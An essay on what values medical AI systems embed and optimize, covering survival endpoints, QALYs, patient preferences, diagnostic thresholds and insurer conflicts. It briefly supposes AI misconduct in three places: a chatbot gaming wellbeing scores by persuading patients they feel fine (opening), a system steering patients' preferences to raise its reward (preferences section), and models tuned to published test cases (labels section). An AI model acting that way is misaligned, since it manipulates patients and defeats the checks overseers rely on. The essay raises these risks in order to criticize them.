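The simplest proposal is to optimize every medical AI system for a hard endpoint such as survival. Hospitals already record deaths, so a regulator could check a company's results and compare two systems on the same scale. Survival is also harder to misreport than wellbeing, because a chatbot rewarded for wellbeing scores might persuade a patient to say she feels fine when she doesn't.

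A fixed endpoint can also protect patients from favouritism, because a system that counts every death equally does not give priority to patients of higher rank. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane of Harvard compares the present moment in medicine to the invention of battlefield triage in the Napoleonic era, which put survival ahead of military rank.

These are good reasons to use deaths to check a system, but weaker reasons to choose treatments by survival alone. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes two equally ill cancer patients, Hal and Sal, who have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each six more months with a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs, while Sal wants to be there when her daughter gives birth in six months. Chemotherapy plausibly benefits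 only Sal, but a system that maximized survival would recommend it to both.

Hard endpoints can also be gamed. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues reported that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, doctors and hospitals responded partly by operating on healthier patients. A regulator could keep most advantages of a hard endpoint by checking a system's survival predictions against actual deaths, without requiring the system to maximize survival.

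### Weights from the public

Many health agencies compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they add, using surveys of the public to weight different states of health. Anyone can look up the weight for severe pain and dispute it. Two patients in the same condition get the same priority, even if one is better at arguing with doctors, and the people who pay for care through taxes or insurance have some say in what that care should achieve. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly argues that AI is an opportunity to state values that doctors have often left unspoken.

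The best-known objection is that QALYs discriminate against disabled people. Suppose a drug would give ten more years to each of two people, one in full health and one whose disability has a utility of 0.7. Saving the healthy person adds 10 QALYs and saving the disabled person adds 7, so a system that maximizes QALYs and has only one dose would give it to the healthy person. In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy", because someone who already has a disability also gets lower priority for life-saving treatment. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

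Defenders of QALYs can answer that the problem arises in choosing between patients, not between treatments for one patient. If the disabled person could take a drug that gives ten years or one that gives eight, the utility of 0.7 applies to both, and the first still gives more QALYs (7 rather than 5.6). They can add that giving the disability a utility of 1 would make a cure for it worthless. In 1995 Peter Singer and colleagues also argued from impartiality that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that gave them the most healthy life on average. That argument depends on accurate utilities, and the public tends to rate life with an illness lower than patients do.

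The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organization that assesses drug prices, also reports a measure that gives every added year of life the same value, whoever receives it. By this measure, both people in the example would gain equally from the drug. But ten added years in bed would also count the same as ten in good health. The measure is therefore fairer than QALYs for deciding whose life to extend, but it is little help to the woman choosing between treatments A and B, who needs to know what her extra months would be like.

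Public weights can also be wrong for a patient who faces no discrimination. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm optimized for QALYs recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. If palliative care would give her four months with a utility of 0.8, and chemotherapy seven months with a utility of 0.4, palliative care scores higher, with 3.2 quality-adjusted months to 2.8. But only chemotherapy would keep her alive until the birth, and a QALY gives that month no more weight than any other month in the same state of health.

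### Weights from the patient

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued for "value-flexible" AI, which responds to each patient's values and treatment goals. McDougall's example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments to doctors. According to McDougall's description, quoted by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela in *Ethics of medical AI*, Watson sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival. Doctors could look up side effects such as vomiting, but the ranking was the same however much a patient wanted to avoid them.

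Doctors used to decide what was good for patients without asking them, and medicine has spent decades moving away from that paternalism. McDougall worries that software with "fixed and covert" values could bring it back. A ranking is harder for a patient to argue with than a paternalistic doctor if neither she nor her doctor knows which values produced it.

Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish between delegating a decision and delegating advice. Watson only advised, so in theory the doctor and patient kept their authority. They admit that the distinction blurs in practice, because Watson produced its own ranked list and a doctor could rely on it a little or completely. McDougall's 2019 reply to Di Nucci, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, maintains that such systems create both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

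In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín gives a reason to think that an AI's advice may weaken a doctor's authority. Doctors may have to justify rejecting a recommendation but usually don't have to justify accepting one. If the patient does badly, a doctor who rejected the advice may look reckless, whereas the blame for following it can be shared with the hospital and the vendor. Doctors therefore have a motive to follow a ranking even when they suspect it doesn't suit the patient.

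Value-flexible AI also has a practical difficulty. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a questionnaire covering everything a patient might care about would be too long to use, while a standard one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild. The answers can also suddenly go out of date, as when a patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering changes her mind after learning that her daughter is pregnant.

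This difficulty is real but probably smaller than they suggest, because a system needs to know only enough to choose between the available treatments. For the woman choosing between A and B, knowing a single trade-off was enough. A due date is harder to anticipate in a questionnaire, but a doctor could learn it by asking whether there is anything she particularly wants to be alive for.

### Predictions without weights

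Another option is for AI systems to predict outcomes and for patients and doctors to do all the weighing. Weinstein (2026), in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, written with the physician Ogan Gurel, describes a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm. An AI symptom checker favoured an invasive procedure, and she arrived frightened, convinced that there was only one right choice. What she most wanted was to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited that better. (Weinstein is a surgeon who works for Microsoft, which develops AI systems.)

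This division of labour has clear advantages. Researchers can check predictions against what happens, and nobody has to turn the teacher's feelings about her grandchildren into a number. She can also consider things no developer thought of.

But many systems give recommendations rather than just predictions, and a doctor who knows what a system optimizes may still not know whether its advice suits the patient. Alice's doctor, Bob, knows that the algorithm optimizes QALYs but not why it recommends palliative care. Muralidharan and colleagues show that he can't dismiss the recommendation just because Alice cares more about the birth than about QALYs. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause more pain than Alice could bear, or that it wouldn't keep her alive until the birth anyway. In either case palliative care would suit her. An algorithm trained to maximize length of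 life could also recommend palliative care, if it predicted that chemotherapy would not help her live longer.

One proposal is to add a second AI model that writes out reasons someone might accept the recommendation. It might write that chemotherapy would give Alice only six more months, with a moderate loss of quality of life. Bob checks the medical facts, and Alice can answer that six months is exactly what she wants. The reasons don't have to be the ones the first model used, as long as they are sound. Such reasons are more useful to Alice than a list of the first model's internal weights. But a language model can write a persuasive case for almost any treatment, so it should probably also have to write the case for the alternative.

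Their argument is strongest against systems that give only a recommendation. If Bob's system gave Alice her chance of being alive in six months (55% with chemotherapy, 15% without it) and her chance of severe pain with each option, she could judge for herself. Muralidharan and colleagues think that even purely factual outputs would still need some justification, but they leave open what it would involve. Someone would also have to choose which outcomes to predict. A forecast of disease-free survival, the outcome Watson used, would not have given Alice the information she needed.

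### The values in a diagnostic threshold

This problem also arises in diagnosis, even though a patient either has cancer or doesn't. A system that reads mammograms typically produces a probability of cancer, and somebody has to choose how high it must be before the system recommends a biopsy. In 2022 Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and colleagues argued that choosing this threshold involves a value judgement, because a lower threshold leads to more needless biopsies but fewer missed cancers.

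The right threshold for a patient depends on how bad each error would be for her. If the probability of cancer is *p*, a biopsy is needless with probability 1 − *p*, and waiting misses a cancer with probability *p*. The expected harms are equal when *p* is

harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + harm of a missed disease).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this result to a model by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The table shows what this means for two women who each have a 10% risk of cancer, with the harm of a needless biopsy set at 1.

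| | Missed cancer 19 times as bad | Missed cancer 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a biopsy | 5% | 20% |
| Expected harm of a biopsy | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Expected harm of waiting | 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Better choice | Biopsy | Waiting |

The women have the same scan and the same risk but should make different choices. A system with a built-in threshold of 15% would advise both to wait, and one with a threshold of 8% would send both for a biopsy. Either system would give one of them the wrong advice, and more accurate probabilities would not change that.

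*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compares a fixed rule for deciding on a prostate cancer biopsy with a model that combines MRI findings and blood tests. With a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers compared with the fixed rule. With a threshold of 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies but missed six more cancers than the rule. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% would therefore spare about 15 men a needless biopsy and miss about six more cancers, or one for every 2.5 men spared. A man should prefer the higher threshold only if he considers a missed cancer less than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

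A patient's values can determine whether a model is worth using. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, analysed 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy because of a high blood test result. Selecting men for biopsy with a statistical model was better than doing a biopsy on everyone only if the lowest risk of cancer at which a man would want a biopsy was at least about 10%, so a man who would want one at a 5% risk had nothing to gain from the model.

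The same reasoning applies to treatment. Suppose a drug seriously harms 2% of the people who take it, but cuts the risk of a serious complication from 20% to 10% in people who have the disease. By Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, a patient who considers the drug's harm and the complication equally bad should take the drug if her probability of having the disease is above 20%. If she considers the drug's harm twice as bad, her threshold is 40%.

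Birch and colleagues recommended either showing the doctor the probability or using a short questionnaire to set a personal threshold, with a clinician involved either way. The questionnaire might ask patients whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer. The wording could shift the answers, and some patients will have no view. Birch and colleagues accepted that a system needs a sensible default threshold for those patients, so developers can't avoid the value judgement entirely.

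### Preferences shaped by illness or pressure

Suppose a woman used to love walking in the hills, but after years of heart failure says she no longer misses it. If an AI system relies on what she says, it will give little weight to a treatment that would let her walk in the hills again. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed preferences of this kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly that people who have lived in poverty for a long time may learn to want very little, so their contentment doesn't show that they have enough.

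But outsiders may be the ones who are mistaken. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of their interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that it is wrong to dismiss such reports as adaptation just because other people find it hard to imagine wanting to be disabled. Everyone's preferences adapt to their circumstances, and few people would discount a mother's love of family life because she cared less about it before she had children.

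In 2002 Paul Menzel and colleagues distinguished several processes that people call adaptation. A patient may learn new skills, take up other activities or change her goals, and each of these can make her life better. She may also deny how ill she is or lower her expectations, which is a weaker reason to think she has lost nothing. Studies of response shift detect changes in people's answers but usually can't show which of these processes caused them.

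How much adaptation matters depends on the decision. When the woman with heart failure chooses her own treatment, her present preferences are the best guide, because she will live with the result. Her doctor can still describe what the treatment would make possible and ask whether she would like to walk in the hills again. When a health service decides how much to spend on preventing heart failure, ratings given by patients who have adapted well could understate what healthy people stand to lose.

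Preferences that may change over time pose a harder problem. A man who has just been paralysed may refuse life-sustaining treatment because he can't imagine being content, although many people in his position later become so. A system that acted at once on his stated preference would leave him no time to adapt, while one that overrode him because of what he might come to feel would be deeply paternalistic. Giving him time, accurate information and a chance to meet people who live with paralysis respects his choice better than either approach.

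Pressure from other people can also shape a patient's preferences. If a woman turns down chemotherapy because she doesn't want to burden her daughter, her doctor could offer transport and home nursing, and ask her again in private. If she then accepts, she had refused mostly because she lacked help. If she still refuses, her concern for her daughter is as much a part of her values as her dislike of nausea.

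Software can add to the pressure on patients. De Melo-Martín describes how a healthy person with a high risk score may come to feel irresponsible for declining more tests. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models may end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies". Such steering is especially worrying in a system rewarded for satisfying preferences, because the system could increase its reward by persuading patients to want whatever is easiest to provide. Doctors could reduce the risk by recording what a patient wants before she sees any recommendation.

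### Patients, clinicians and payers

A patient's preferences can be entirely her own and still conflict with what other people need. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses such conflicts in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026), an essay on whom medical AI works for. He points out that patients, clinicians, hospitals, insurers and manufacturers have never wanted quite the same things. AI could spread one group's priorities much faster than individual doctors could.

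Wachter's simplest case is a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no signs of anything serious. Guidelines advise against an MRI scan, which is more likely to produce a false alarm than to help him. A system tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits or to increase its income might recommend the scan anyway. The patient's interests don't conflict with society's here, since neither benefits from the scan, and a system that recommends it has the wrong objective.

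Wachter also imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. A system tuned to help each patient would recommend it every time, and Wachter thinks optimizing care this way would lead society toward bankruptcy. But making cost-effectiveness the default would quickly bring accusations of "AI death panels". Another example is a 58-year-old woman with obesity, prediabetes and early sleep apnoea, whose doctor thinks a weight-loss drug could change her future. A system tuned to an insurer's short-term costs might well advise against it.

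Better ways of asking patients what they value can't resolve the Alzheimer's case. Suppose a health service has $10 million, which could buy the drug for 40 people for a year or contribute $25,000 each towards home care for 400 others. The 40 patients may sincerely want the drug, but asking them doesn't show how much the other 400 people need care. Rationing ventilators raises the same problem. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists factors people might weigh in such cases, including the chance and length of survival, quality of life, dependants and past injustice.

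Because people disagree about these weights, some philosophers have looked for a fair procedure instead. In 1997 Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed that an insurer or health service should publish its reasons for a limit, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and let patients appeal. A cost limit hidden in an AI system's treatment advice fails the first condition, and patients can't appeal a limit they don't know about. It would be more honest for the system to show which treatment best fits the patient's values, and then to state separately whether her insurer or health service will pay for it and why. Some patients will be upset to learn about a treatment they can't have, but they will know whom to challenge.

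This issue is already the subject of lawsuits in the United States. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, report that patients and families are suing UnitedHealth for allegedly using a tool called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to predict when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in coverage decisions. Plaintiffs in a similar case accuse Humana, another insurer, of imposing a standard recovery time on patients who needed longer. If the allegations are true, the assurance that an AI only predicts gives patients little protection, because an insurer can use an estimate that most people recover in 20 days to stop paying on day 21.

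### Labels for a model's values

Hospitals could detect such priorities more easily if developers had to disclose them. In 2026, a group led by Kohane that included the lawyer Susan Wolf proposed a label called "Values In the Model" (University of Minnesota, *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*). Basu compares it to the nutrition label on food. The proposed label would describe a system's default values and separate values about sharing resources from values about the care of one patient.

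The group wants to fill in the labels partly by testing models on a library of cases in which values conflict. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and doctors must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Preventing harm came first for 53% of clinicians, and her autonomy came first for 47%. The answers of 14 language models were also divided. Testers would put the same cases to patients, clinicians, insurers and others, so that a hospital could see whether a model agrees with insurers more often than with patients. Kohane also runs the Human Values Project, which compares models' answers with the decisions of communities in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities.

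Basu's pilot suggests that one label per model may be too crude. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 out of 5 for intensity in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated both of its recommendations 2. The pilot used only one case from each specialty, so the difference may come from the particular patients. Labels would also go out of date when developers released a new version. Developers could also train a model to do well on published test cases, so testers would have to keep replacing the cases.

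Muralidharan and colleagues' argument about Bob and Alice applies to labels too. The woman with cancer might learn from a label that a system tends to favour longer survival, but not whether its recommendation of treatment A is right for her. Wachter's own proposal, according to Owens and Bettelheim, is for tools to give clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. A hospital could use labels to choose which system to buy, and the woman's doctor could then use that system to show her both treatments side by side.
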